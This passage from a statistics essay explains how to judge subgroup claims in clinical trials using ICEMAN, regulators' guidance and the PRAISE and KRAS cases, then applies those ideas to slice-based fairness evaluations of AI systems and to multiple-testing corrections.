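A subgroup difference is more credible if the researchers correctly predicted which group would benefit more. Writing in the protocol that an effect "may vary by age" earns almost no credit, because it doesn't say which age group will benefit more. A chance difference falls in the predicted direction half the time, so a correct prediction is only modest evidence in itself, but it usually means that the researchers had a specific reason for making it. A wrong prediction counts heavily against the claim. In a trial of two drugs for septic shock, for example, the investigators expected vasopressin to do better in the sicker patients, but it seemed to do better in the less sick ones. The trial of aspirin after mini-strokes, which led the FDA to approve aspirin for men only, also does poorly on this criterion because its investigators had not predicted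 a direction.

A subgroup difference is more credible if an earlier trial found the same pattern. One trial found that a low-carbohydrate diet was better than a low-fat diet for people who secrete a lot of insulin and worse for people who secrete little (p = 0.01). An earlier trial had found the same pattern (p = 0.02), so the claim gets the highest rating for earlier evidence. Raters should not expect the difference to be the same size in every trial, and some trials will show a difference in the wrong direction by chance.

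The panel disagreed most about these bands for the interaction p-value, and Schandelmaier and colleagues call them arbitrary. Some methodologists would set stricter bands, but most trials have so little power to detect interactions that nearly every claim would then get the worst answer. *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* describes a trend towards a looser threshold of 0.10, on the grounds that missing a real difference may do more harm than reporting a false one.

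A small p-value is less convincing when real differences are rare. Suppose that one in twenty tested interactions is real, and that a trial has a 30% chance of detecting a real one. In 1,000 tests at the 0.05 threshold, there would be 15 true positives (30% of 50) and about 48 false positives (5% of 950), so about a quarter of the significant results would be real. At a threshold of 0.005, just under half would be. If biology and earlier studies instead gave each interaction a 50% chance of being real, 86% of the significant results would be real even at the 0.05 threshold. These starting probabilities are illustrative, but they show why ICEMAN gives the p-value no more weight than the other questions.

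A subgroup difference is less credible when researchers have tested many possible modifiers. In a trial of surgery to clear the carotid arteries, which supply the brain, the operation seemed less beneficial for patients on low-dose aspirin. The investigators had tested more than 20 characteristics without correcting for the number of tests. A later trial randomly assigned surgical patients to low or high doses of aspirin, and those on low doses did better. Specifying a modifier in advance does not solve this problem if the researchers also specified two dozen others.

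**Cut points.** Age, blood pressure and time are continuous, so an analyst who tries many places to divide them can usually find one that produces a difference. In a breast cancer trial, analysts split patients at the 75th percentile of a chromosome damage score and stated that they had searched for the cut point with the largest difference. Even then, the interaction was not significant (p = 0.17).

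The rater then marks an overall rating on a line with four zones, which correspond roughly to the probability that the difference is real: very low (less than 25%), low (25–50%), moderate (50–75%) and high (more than 75%). One "definitely less credible" answer usually limits the rating to moderate, and two limit it to low, however small the p-value. Two "probably less credible" answers also limit it to moderate. The advice is to use the trial's overall result for every subgroup if the rating is low or very low, and separate estimates if it is moderate or high.

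The manual works through CRASH-2, a trial of tranexamic acid for injured patients with serious bleeding. The drug reduced the risk of bleeding to death by 32% when given within an hour of the injury and by 21% between one and three hours, but seemed to increase it by 44% after that. The interaction p-value was below 0.0001. The investigators had chosen the three time bands in advance, and the result held when they analysed time as a continuous variable. They said they had also predicted the direction of the difference, but the protocol did not record this. No earlier trial had shown the same pattern, and the overall credibility rating is moderate.

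It is still unclear how well ICEMAN works. When Schandelmaier and colleagues published it, they had not yet tested whether different raters give the same claim the same rating, and they did not know whether highly rated claims hold up better in later trials. They doubted that anyone would ever have enough data to find out, because researchers rarely try to replicate subgroup findings.

### What regulators ask for

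Drug regulators distinguish between showing subgroup results and drawing conclusions from them. FDA regulations require companies to present effectiveness results by sex, age and race, whether or not these groups seem to differ. Under ICH E9, the statistical guideline that American, European and Japanese regulators agreed on in 1998, most subgroup analyses count as exploratory. Companies should do an interaction test before looking within subgroups. Regulators are unlikely to accept a claim that a drug works if it rests only on exploratory subgroup analyses.

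The European Medicines Agency (EMA) adopted a separate guideline on subgroups in 2019. The agency wants companies to discuss, when planning a trial, which characteristics might change the drug's effect and why. Assessors then consider biological plausibility and replication as well as the statistics, an approach similar to ICEMAN's. They are most sceptical when a trial has failed overall and the company argues that the drug worked in a subgroup.

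Regulators have nevertheless acted on subgroup results. Sherry and colleagues note that regulators approved some cancer drugs for all the patients in a trial because of a positive result in one subgroup, and approved others only for a subgroup even though the trial as a whole was positive.

*How to report and discuss subgroup analyses in clinical practice guidelines* proposes that committees writing treatment guidelines adopt a subgroup finding only if the trial showed a meaningful benefit overall, the characteristic defining the subgroup was fixed before randomization, and the interaction test showed a meaningful difference. A p-value below 0.05 meets the last condition, and one between 0.05 and 0.15 counts as plausible. The first condition would exclude many false findings from failed trials. It would also exclude a true finding that a drug helps half the patients and harms the other half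 about as much, because the drug's average effect would be close to zero.

### How subgroup claims have fared

Most published subgroup claims would fail these checks. *Credibility of claims of subgroup effects in randomised controlled trials* (Sun, Briel and colleagues, 2012) examined 64 trials from 2007 whose researchers claimed a subgroup difference in the main outcome. Only six reported a significant interaction test, and only four had correctly predicted the direction of the difference. Of the 64 claims, 54 met four or fewer of ten credibility criteria. The 20 claims that the researchers made most confidently did little better than the rest.

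In *Evaluation of evidence of statistical support and corroboration of subgroup claims* (2017), Wallach and colleagues calculated their own interaction tests for 117 subgroup claims from the abstracts of 64 trials. They found a significant interaction for 46 claims (39%). Of those 46, the trial researchers had specified 13 in advance and corrected one for multiple testing. Other researchers had tried to confirm only five of the 46, and none of those attempts found a significant difference.

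Five failures in five retests is a poor record, but it is weak evidence about subgroup claims in general. If half of all such claims were real and every retest were perfect, there would still be a 3% chance of five failures in a row. Retests are also far from perfect, and a non-significant one may have been too small to detect a real difference. Concluding that two trials disagree because the first was significant and the second was not would be a version of the men-and-women mistake. The result is more persuasive because the differences also shrank in every meta-analysis that combined the available trials.

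Later surveys found similar results. Of the 115 claimed sex differences that Kastrati and colleagues checked, 27 had a significant interaction, 39 did not, and the other 49 had too little data to test. UpToDate, a reference work for doctors, mentioned four of the 27 but did not recommend treating men and women differently because of any of them. Some of the 27 are probably chance findings too. *Age-treatment subgroup analyses in Cochrane intervention reviews* cites an earlier study of 41 reviews in which 7% of 109 tests for a sex difference were significant, when chance alone would produce about 5%.

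Sherry and colleagues applied ICEMAN to cancer trials. They found 379 trials that reported subgroup analyses, 4,148 analyses in all, and only one trial had corrected for the number of analyses. If none of the differences were real and every analysis had included an interaction test, about 207 would have been significant at the 0.05 level. The trial researchers claimed 101 differences, of which Sherry and colleagues rated 94 as low or very low in credibility, seven as moderate and none as high. A single reviewer gave all the ratings, and ICEMAN's reliability is unknown, but higher ratings would have been hard to justify. In 78 cases, the researchers had either tested more than ten modifiers without correction or described the analysis as exploratory, and only five claims had an interaction p-value of 0.01 or less. Trials that had missed their main goal ran about two more subgroup analyses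 on average than trials that had met it, and their subgroup claims were more likely to lack an interaction test.

Planning has not improved much either. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effect Modification Analyses in Individual Participant Data Meta-Analyses*, examined protocols for meta-analyses that pool individual patients' records. Such meta-analyses have far more power to detect interactions than single trials. Of 336 protocols that planned subgroup analyses, 12 predicted the direction of the subgroup difference and about half planned an interaction test. In 15 of 156 finished reports, analyses described as prespecified were missing from the protocol, so a rater who relies on the report alone will sometimes give too much credit.

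*Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs* (Selby, Maas and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 reports that used models to predict which patients benefit most. Models that rank patients by their risk of a bad outcome, and then compare the benefit at each level of risk, met the criteria for credibility 87% of the time, compared with 32% for models that search directly for characteristics that change the treatment's effect. The gap is not very surprising, because the absolute benefit can differ between patients even when the relative effect is the same. For example, a drug that cuts everyone's risk of death by a fifth prevents four deaths per hundred patients whose risk is 20%, and one per hundred whose risk is 5%. This is why ICEMAN raters have to choose a scale before they start.

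### Amlodipine and KRAS

Amlodipine treats high blood pressure and angina, which is chest pain caused by narrowed coronary arteries. The Prospective Randomized Amlodipine Survival Evaluation (PRAISE), published in 1996, tested it in 1,153 patients with severe heart failure. The investigators randomized patients with heart failure from coronary disease (ischaemic) separately from those with heart failure from other causes (non-ischaemic). The main outcome, death or a serious cardiovascular event, occurred in 39% of patients on amlodipine and 42% on placebo, a difference that was not statistically significant.

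Among the 732 ischaemic patients, 40% died in each group. Among the 421 non-ischaemic patients, 22% died on amlodipine and 35% on placebo. The interaction test for deaths gave a p-value of 0.004. This finding was much stronger than most of those in the surveys because it had a proper test and involved a characteristic that the investigators had considered important enough to stratify the randomization by.

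A second trial, PRAISE-2, then enrolled 1,654 non-ischaemic patients. Of these, 34% died on amlodipine and 32% on placebo. The estimated effect was a 9% increase in the death rate, with a 95% confidence interval from an 8% reduction to a 29% increase. This interval rules out anything like the 46% reduction that PRAISE had found in the same kind of patient.

Another subgroup difference, from trials of colorectal cancer drugs, has held up. Cetuximab and panitumumab are antibodies that block the epidermal growth factor receptor (EGFR), a protein on the surface of cells that signals them to grow. The signal passes through another protein, KRAS. In about 40% of these cancers, a mutation leaves KRAS permanently switched on, so blocking the receptor should achieve little. Small studies from 2006 onwards found that tumours with the mutation rarely responded to the drugs.

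In 2008, researchers tested stored tumour samples from a randomized trial of panitumumab. The drug cut the rate of progression or death by 55% in patients without the mutation and by 1% in patients with it. A second group did the same with a trial of cetuximab later that year. Patients without the mutation typically lived 9.5 months if they received the drug and 4.8 months if they didn't, while patients with the mutation lived 4.5 months with the drug and 4.6 months without it. In 2009, the FDA changed both drugs' labels to advise against using them in patients with the mutation.

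| | Amlodipine and the cause of heart failure | EGFR antibodies and KRAS |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted direction | Unclear; the drug's use in angina suggested the opposite | Yes, from the biology |
| Earlier evidence | Little | Small studies, then a randomized trial |
| Interaction p-value for survival | 0.004 | 0.01 (cetuximab trial) |
| Result in another trial | No benefit | Same pattern |

Judged by the p-value for survival, the PRAISE finding would have looked more credible than the KRAS finding, even though it was wrong. For the time until the cancer progressed, the KRAS interaction was much stronger, with p-values below 0.001 in both trials. The ICEMAN questions about direction and earlier evidence are the ones that distinguish the two findings. Nobody had a good reason beforehand to expect that a drug for coronary disease would save only patients without it. The guideline committees'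 rule about overall benefit would also have distinguished the findings, since PRAISE failed on its main outcome.

But a rater using ICEMAN could have given the PRAISE finding a moderate rating, even after judging the prediction vague and the earlier evidence weak. The advice for moderate ratings is to use separate estimates for each subgroup. A doctor who followed that advice would have prescribed amlodipine to non-ischaemic patients, and only the second trial showed that this was a mistake.

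### Which criteria carry over to AI systems

The check that comes before ICEMAN's five questions applies to AI evaluations almost unchanged. An evaluator should define slices by what goes into the system or by who is using it, and avoid anything the system's behaviour can change. For example, suppose a chatbot fails more often in conversations of more than twenty messages. If its mistakes make users ask again, the failures lengthen the conversations, and the slice has the same flaw as length of stay in the insulin trial.

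The questions about direction and cut points also apply to AI evaluations. Before running the test, an evaluator can write down a prediction that the system will fail more often on questions from non-native speakers, or decide what counts as a long document. This takes little effort and prevents the evaluator from later choosing the direction or cut point that makes the results look most convincing.

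For an AI system, the interaction test becomes a test of whether failure rates differ between slices. ICEMAN's p-value bands need changing for this use because Schandelmaier and colleagues chose them for trials with low power. With 50,000 questions in each of two slices and a failure rate of around 20%, a gap of less than one percentage point would fall in the band that ICEMAN treats as the strongest evidence. ICEMAN deliberately leaves out whether a difference is large enough to matter, so an AI evaluator also needs to set a margin for the smallest gap that matters.

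ICEMAN's bands for the number of modifiers are of little use for AI audits. An audit like the one by Rahul and colleagues, with hundreds of combinations, is far beyond the limit of ten. Researchers can also get full credit by correcting for the number of tests, and for most AI audits this is the only realistic way to get it.

ICEMAN's overall rating needs a different default when it is applied to AI systems. Its current default is to treat a weakly supported difference as probably not real and recommend the overall result for everyone. That is reasonable for drugs, because few subgroup differences have held up, but there is no reason to assume that an AI system's failure rate is similarly uniform. For example, the model that Repantis and colleagues tested failed far more often on questions that needed three lookups. When the evidence about a slice is weak, it is safer to call its failure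 rate unknown than to assume that it matches the average.

For AI systems, the question about earlier evidence changes most. ICEMAN raters search the literature for a similar trial and usually find none, and running a new one takes years. PRAISE-2, for example, needed 1,654 patients with severe heart failure. An AI evaluator who finds 15 failures in 50 questions from non-native speakers can often write or collect another 500 questions and run them the same week. If the true failure rate is 30% and the overall rate is 20%, the gap will be more than five standard errors. A result from an earlier version of the system is weaker evidence, because retraining may have changed the behaviour.

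The second run needs new questions, because repeating the original 50 would show only how much the system's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Even with new questions, a rerun repeats any systematic error in the test, such as a grader that marks unusual phrasing as wrong. Some new examples are also hard to get, such as medical scans that specialists must label or conversations with users from a small community. When new examples are easy to get, though, an evaluation report that claims a slice gap without a rerun should be considered less credible than a trial report that claims a subgroup difference without a replication.

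Easy reruns would also let evaluators check the criteria themselves. They could use an adapted ICEMAN to rate a few hundred claims that an AI system fails particular users, test all of the claims again on new examples, and see whether the highly rated ones replicate more often. Schandelmaier and colleagues have invited ICEMAN users to send in their ratings for a similar check on trials, but they have to wait for other researchers to run the replications.

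## What is compared when an AI system is tested across slices

An interaction test in a clinical trial compares two treatment effects, which are themselves differences, so the result is a difference between differences. The finding that a chatbot fails non-native speakers more often comes from a simpler comparison. Everyone in the test used the same chatbot, so the evaluator compares two failure rates.

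A characteristic that predicts how often an AI system fails is closest to what medicine calls a prognostic factor, which predicts how patients will do regardless of treatment. Older people are more likely to die after a heart attack with or without aspirin, so age is a prognostic factor. Age would be an effect modifier only if aspirin worked better in one age group than in another. *Research methods for subgrouping low back pain* explains that researchers cannot tell the two apart when every patient in a study receives the same treatment. The same is true when an evaluation covers only one AI system. If the system fails on 30% of questions from non-native speakers and 20% of other questions, the non-native speakers' questions may be hard for any system, or this system may handle them unusually badly.

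### Two null hypotheses

The slice gap is a system's failure rate in a slice minus its failure rate in a reference group, such as all other users. For one system, the null hypothesis is that there is no gap:

p(slice) − p(reference) = 0.

Testing it answers the question of whether these users get a worse service than others.

A true interaction needs a second version of the system, or a second condition, such as showing the system a user's profile and then hiding it. The null hypothesis is that the change has the same effect in both groups:

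[p_new(slice) − p_old(slice)] − [p_new(reference) − p_old(reference)] = 0.

Testing this one answers the question of whether an update, or a profile, helps or harms these users more than others.

Either hypothesis can be true when the other is false. If an update cuts failures from 30% to 20% in the slice and from 20% to 10% elsewhere, the interaction is zero, but the slice gap is still ten points. If it cuts them from 30% to 15% in the slice and from 20% to 15% elsewhere, the gap has disappeared and the interaction is ten points.

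A trial shows each patient's outcome under either treatment or control, but evaluators can give the same question to both versions of an AI system. Comparing the two versions' answers question by question removes much of the noise that comes from some questions being harder than others.

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) looked for interactions of this kind in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*. They gave language models transcripts of a game in which one player gives clues to a secret word, and asked the models to guess the word. Before any fine-tuning to follow instructions, Mistral guessed about 8% of the words, whether the players spoke American, Nigerian or Indian English. One round of fine-tuning raised its accuracy by 29.3 percentage points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian and 15.2 for Indian, which opened a gap of about 14 points between American and Indian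 English. Testing only the finished model would have revealed the gap, but not that it came from fine-tuning.

More recent training methods can have a similar effect. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, trained a small model with reinforcement learning, which rewards responses that a second model scores highly. Its responses improved overall, but they also differed more between prompts that were identical except for a person's race or gender. The differences grew partly because the scoring model gave the same response a higher score when the prompt described a white or male person.

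An interaction test can also help to rule out a suspected cause. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave language models reasoning problems in both Standard American English and African American Vernacular English. The models did worse on the second version, although the two had the same meaning. One possible cause was the tokenizer, which splits text into chunks before the model reads it and tends to split dialect words into more pieces. When Yang made nine models read the text character by character instead, the accuracy gap widened in five and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall. This is only weak evidence that the tokenizer doesn't matter, because a simple count of how many gaps widened or narrowed would have been significant only if at least eight of the nine had moved in the same direction.

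### Changing one word

Evaluators often test for bias by changing a single attribute in a prompt, such as a patient's gender, and counting how often the answer changes. Changing the attribute also changes the wording, so that count should be compared with how often the answer changes after an edit that leaves the attribute alone. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Compared to What?* using 919 medical exam questions. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time when they changed the patient's gender and 14.1% of the time when they only paraphrased one sentence, so most of the apparent sensitivity to gender was sensitivity to wording.

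When an earlier study of medical advice was repeated with paraphrases as the comparison, only five of 120 tests were significant at the 0.05 threshold, and chance alone would produce about six. The same approach detected clear gender bias in a model that predicts people's occupations from their biographies, so it can detect real effects.

However, a model can be biased even if changing a patient from male to female alters its answers only as often as a paraphrase does. The paraphrase might push as many answers one way as the other, while the gender change might mostly push them towards less treatment. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend also measuring the direction of the changes.

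Prompts that are supposed to be matched may differ in more than the attribute being tested. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted 9,450 prompts into groups of five that should have differed only in a person's race, and found other differences in the text in 91% of the groups.

### The reference group

The size of a slice gap depends on the reference group. Suppose non-native speakers ask 40% of all questions, and the system fails on 30% of theirs and 20% of the rest. The gap is ten percentage points if the reference group is everyone else, but six if it is all users, because the overall failure rate of 24% includes their failures too.

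*VibE* (2025), a tool for finding errors in image models, compares a subgroup with the whole dataset or with another subgroup, and treats the two as different only if their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. This rule misses many differences that would be significant in an ordinary test, because when two separate groups have equally wide intervals that only just touch, the p-value for the difference is already about 0.006.

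The meval toolbox compares each slice with a reference group of people who differ from it on every attribute that defines it. For women under 25, the reference group is everyone aged 25 or over who is not a woman. Sutariya and Petersen chose this rule because comparing every pair of slices would require far too many tests, and it is unclear what a comparison between women and young women would mean. Fixing the reference group in advance also prevents analysts from choosing whichever comparison looks worst.

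But the rule leaves out older women and young men, who could show where the problem lies. Consider these failure rates:

| | Under 25 | 25 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 30% | 25% |
| Men | 25% | 20% |

The system does ten points worse with young women than with older men. Five of those points come from being young and five from being a woman, and the combination adds nothing (30 − 25 − 25 + 20 = 0). An evaluator who saw only the ten-point gap might collect more data on young women, even though the system does worse with young people and women generally.

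The rule leaves out more people as the number of attributes grows. If a slice consists of one of two sexes, one of five age bands, one of six regions and one of four languages, and all combinations are equally common, the reference group contains a quarter of the users, and nearly three quarters are in neither the slice nor the reference group.

Other comparisons are sometimes more informative. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) discuss Gender Shades, a study of three commercial programs that guessed people's gender from photographs. The programs made more errors on darker-skinned women than on women overall or darker-skinned people overall. Comparing darker-skinned women only with lighter-skinned men, as meval would, could not have shown this.

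### The margin

The usual null hypothesis is that the gap is exactly zero, but few people would change a system because of a gap of half a point. An evaluator who cares only about gaps above five points should test that instead:

p(slice) − p(reference) ≤ 0.05.

A test of whether a gap differs from zero and a test of whether it exceeds a five-point margin can give different results. With 10,000 questions in each group and failure rates of 22% and 20%, the two-point gap differs significantly from zero (p < 0.001), but there is no evidence that it exceeds five points. With 200 questions in each group and failure rates of 30% and 20%, the ten-point gap differs significantly from zero (p = 0.02) but is not significantly above five points (p = 0.12). Using a margin prevents false alarms about trivial gaps, but confirming a serious gap then takes more data.

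In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) test whether a deployed model's performance has dropped by more than a set margin in any subgroup above a minimum size. Suppose a model that predicts which patients will be readmitted is 85% accurate in one hospital and 83% in another. Average accuracy is only slightly lower in the second hospital, but the drop may be much larger for some patients. Experts choose the margin and minimum size in advance, because staff who receive too many alarms about negligible changes start to ignore them.

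This test would also flag a model that got worse for everybody by more than the tolerance, even if no group was affected more than another, so it is not quite an interaction test. Flagging such a decline is useful for safety, but it doesn't establish that a particular group needs a separate remedy.

### The scale

AI evaluators, like ICEMAN raters, have to choose a scale before they start. Suppose an update lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.4 in two slices, so the odds fall by a third in each:

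| | Harder questions | Easier questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 50% | 90% |
| Accuracy after | 40% | 86% |
| Accuracy lost | 10 points | 4 points |
| Change in the odds of a correct answer | −33% | −33% |
| Increase in the number of failures | 20% | 42% |

The update harms the harder slice more in percentage points, but the easier slice more in terms of the relative increase in failures. It harms both equally on the odds scale, so there is no interaction on that scale. All three descriptions are correct because they measure harm differently.

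*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that if two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on at least one scale. So whenever two slices have different failure rates and an update changes performance, an evaluator can find a scale on which the update's effect differs between the slices. Percentage points are usually the best scale for decisions about users because they give the number of extra failures per hundred questions.

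Some findings do not depend on the scale. If two slices have the same failure rate, there is no gap on any scale. Dukes and colleagues note that a treatment that helps one group and harms another also does so on any scale, and the same is true of an update that helps native speakers and harms non-native speakers.

### Gaps caused by the mix of cases

A gap in failure rates between groups can be real, large and statistically significant even when the system handles everyone the same way. The language model that Repantis and colleagues tested failed on 65% of questions that needed three lookups and 7.5% of the rest. If 40% of non-native speakers' questions and 20% of other users' questions needed three lookups, the model would fail on about 30% of non-native speakers' questions and 19% of other users' questions. That gap of more than ten points would exist even if the model never reacted to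 non-native speakers' English.

In medical tests, a common cause of such gaps is a difference in the base rate, the share of people in a group who have the disease. For example, a model might correctly identify 60% of malignant skin lesions and 95% of benign ones in every group. Its accuracy would be 94% in a group where 2% of lesions are malignant and 88% in a group where 20% are, because it misclassifies malignant lesions more often.

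Sutariya and Petersen found what looks like this pattern when they used meval on a model that classifies skin lesions. Accuracy differed significantly between groups of patients, apparently because their base rates differed. They found no significant differences in the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the model gives a random malignant lesion a higher score than a random benign one. AUROC does not depend on the base rate. But for some groups meval could not calculate a confidence interval, so it may have missed real differences.

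Their second case involved chest X-rays. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* had raised the concern that such models wrongly label patients from under-served groups healthy, so that these patients miss out on treatment. Sutariya and Petersen trained their own model and tested it on 1,757 images for the label "no finding", which means that the X-ray shows no disease. They confirmed a significant gap between racial groups in specificity, which here is the share of patients with a disease whom the model does not label healthy. Again, they found no significant difference in AUROC.

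The gap can harm patients despite the AUROC result. The model seemed about equally good at ranking Black and white patients by how healthy their X-rays looked, but the same cut-off score produced different mixes of errors in the two groups. A hospital has to use some cut-off, and the model's good average performance does not help a patient who is wrongly sent home. The AUROC result is still useful to developers because it suggests checking the scores and the cut-off before retraining the model to recognize disease better.

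*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found a related pattern in a newer chest X-ray model. The model tended to raise false alarms less often in groups where it missed disease more often. A badly placed cut-off would produce this trade-off, whereas a model that was worse at reading one group's X-rays could make more errors of both kinds.

### Why the best possible model can perform unequally

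Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that equal performance is an unreliable standard of fairness when populations really differ, even if the data are plentiful and representative and the model is as good as it can be.

One causal diagram has three points: a patient's group, the patient's characteristics and the disease. An arrow runs from the characteristics to the disease because some of them, such as blood pressure, affect who gets it. A two-headed arrow joins the group and the characteristics because some unmeasured factor, perhaps poverty, affects blood pressure and is more common in one group. No arrow joins the group directly to the disease, so two patients with the same characteristics have the same risk whichever group they belong to, and the best possible model makes the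 same prediction for both.

A model that predicts as well as its information allows can still make more mistakes in one group than in another. Suppose some patients have a 5% risk of the disease and others a 40% risk, and the data can't distinguish them further. The best guess for every patient is "no disease", which is wrong for 5% of the low-risk patients and 40% of the high-risk ones. If 20% of one group are high-risk, the model is wrong for 12% of that group. If half of another group are high-risk, it is wrong for 22.5%. The error rates differ by 10.5 percentage points, even though no model using the same information could do better in either group.

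To find out whether characteristics explain a gap, Pfohl and colleagues reweight the whole population's results to match one group's mix of patients, then compare them with that group's results. In this example, high-risk patients would count for half of the reweighted population, so its error rate would also be 22.5% and the gap would disappear.

The right adjustment depends on the causal diagram. If groups differ only in how common a disease is, and the disease causes the characteristics, as a cancer causes the appearance of a lesion, evaluators should match the groups on the disease. If the same characteristics imply different risks in different groups, adjusting for either the disease or the characteristics will not explain the gap, and a model that ignores group membership will misjudge some people's risk. On US census data, adjusting for characteristics explained much of the gap between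 racial and ethnic groups for a model predicting who earns more than $50,000, but generally did not for a model predicting who has public health insurance.

Adjustment can also hide a defect. Suppose developers collected too few examples of high-risk patients, and the model is wrong about 60% of them instead of 40%. The error rate would rise in both groups, and would rise more in the group with more high-risk patients, but reweighting would again remove the whole gap. Pfohl and colleagues warn that their method cannot distinguish a gap that even the best model would have from one caused by a badly fitted model.

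Selection bias is harder to deal with, because it affects the data themselves. In one of their simulations, the records include 80% of the healthy people in both groups, but 50% of the sick people in the first group and only 25% in the second. This could happen if the second group had less access to hospitals. Among recorded patients whose true risk is 50%, 38% of the first group and 24% of the second have the disease. A model that fits the records perfectly would underestimate the risk in both groups, and more so in the second. If it were evaluated on the same records, its predictions would appear accurate, because the same patients would be missing from the test. A larger sample or a stricter significance test would not reveal the problem, so the evaluator has to know, or assume, how people came to be in the data.

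### Separating causes by design

Barocas and colleagues describe three ways to deal with other factors when designing an evaluation. One is to use data that reflect the people and conditions the system will encounter in practice. This gives a realistic failure rate but does not separate the possible causes. For example, NIST found that face-recognition systems more often failed to match two photographs of the same person if that person was Asian. It noted that differences in the time between the photographs might explain this.

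Testers can also hold the other factors constant. Researchers testing speech recognition had Black and white speakers say the same words, so the higher error rates for Black speakers were probably due to how the systems processed sound, rather than to vocabulary or grammar. The matched problems in Yang's study of dialects serve the same purpose. But holding a factor constant can hide a problem that appears only under other conditions. Poor lighting makes face detection worse for everyone, especially people with darker skin, so a test in good light would miss part of the gap.

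The third method is to test a range of conditions and analyse them together. Barocas and colleagues consider it the most conclusive, but it needs enough examples of every combination of conditions.

### Who bears the failure

People in a slice suffer the failures whatever the cause, so explaining a gap does not make it acceptable. If a face-recognition system fails more often on hairstyles that are more common among women, adjusting for hairstyle would remove the gap between men and women from the report, but women would still be locked out of their accounts more often than men. Barocas and colleagues think it reasonable to attribute such a gap to gender, even though hairstyle is the immediate cause.

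Pfohl and colleagues restrict their argument about the best possible model to cases where accurate predictions for every group would serve the goal of fairness, and they leave open whether that is the right goal. A model can also only be the best possible for the information it receives, and people choose what information to give it. In the example with two kinds of patients, retraining would not reduce the 40% error rate among high-risk patients, but a blood test that told them apart might. Until one was available, a hospital could have doctors examine those patients instead of relying on the model.

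An evaluation should therefore report the unadjusted gap even when it also reports an adjusted one, because the unadjusted gap shows users how often the system fails people like them. The adjusted gap is mainly useful for choosing a remedy. If non-native speakers' questions fail more often because the questions need more lookups, developers should improve multi-step lookups, since training the model on more non-native English would achieve little.

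## Correcting for the number of slices tested

An evaluator who tests one slice usually tests several others too, and each test adds another chance of a false positive. Suppose tests of ten slices gave these p-values:

0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018, 0.024, 0.041, 0.09, 0.21, 0.48, 0.77.

Six of the p-values are below 0.05. The usual corrections would flag two slices if the evaluator wants to limit the chance of any false flag (the FWER), or five if the evaluator wants to limit the expected share of flags that are false (the FDR).

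### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

Bonferroni's correction is the simplest way to control the FWER:

1. Divide 0.05 by the number of tests. With ten tests, the threshold is 0.005.
2. Flag every slice with a p-value at or below the threshold.

This flags two slices. If no slice has a real gap, each test has at most a 0.5% chance of a false positive, so the chance of at least one false positive across the ten tests is at most 5%, however much the slices overlap.

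Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, improved on Bonferroni by relaxing the threshold after each flag:

1. Compare the smallest p-value with 0.05/10. If it is larger, stop and flag nothing.
2. Otherwise flag that slice, and compare the next p-value with 0.05/9, the one after with 0.05/8, and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold.

Suppose seven of the ten slices have no real gap. All seven stay on the list until Holm's procedure wrongly flags one of them, so the threshold for that first false flag is at most 0.05/7. The chance that any of the seven has a p-value that small is at most 5%, the same limit as Bonferroni's. Holm's procedure never flags fewer slices than Bonferroni's and sometimes flags more. In Holm's example, with four large effects, two moderate ones and four that were zero, it raised the chance of detecting both moderate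 effects from 44% to 57%.

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a procedure that controls the FDR instead:

1. Rank the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Multiply each rank by 0.05/10 to get its threshold.
3. Find the largest p-value that is at or below its own threshold. Flag that slice and every slice with a smaller p-value.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
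|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.09 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.21 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.48 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

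Holm's procedure stops at the third slice because that slice's p-value, 0.012, is above the threshold of 0.0063. On this list it flags the same two slices as Bonferroni's, while Benjamini-Hochberg flags five.

Flagging every slice with a p-value of 0.024 or less would produce at most 10 × 0.024 = 0.24 false flags on average, which is 4.8% of the five flags and just within the limit. Including the sixth slice would raise the cutoff to 0.041 and the average to at most 0.41 false flags. That is 6.8% of six flags, which is over the limit, so the procedure stops at five.

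### What a reader can conclude

A reader who sees six flagged slices and no correction knows only that each test had a 5% chance of a false positive if its slice had no real gap. If none of the ten slices tested had a real gap, and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false flag was 40%.

The two flags from Bonferroni or Holm have a much stronger guarantee. Over many such audits, at most 5% would contain any false flags, so a reader can cite either slice on its own.

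The five flags from Benjamini-Hochberg are probably mostly right. The 5% limit applies to the average share of false flags over many audits, not to each slice on the list. The evidence is much weaker for the slice with a p-value of 0.024 than for the one with 0.001. The average also counts audits with no flags as having no errors. If a system has no real gaps, up to 5% of audits will still flag something, and every flag in those audits will be false.

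Benjamini and Hochberg proved their result for independent tests. In a trial, the tests can become dependent even when the subgroups don't overlap. Zhang and Gao (2025) point out in *Powerful randomization tests for subgroup analysis* that this happens when analysts fit one model to all the patients and use it in every subgroup's test.

### Overlapping slices and the max-T test

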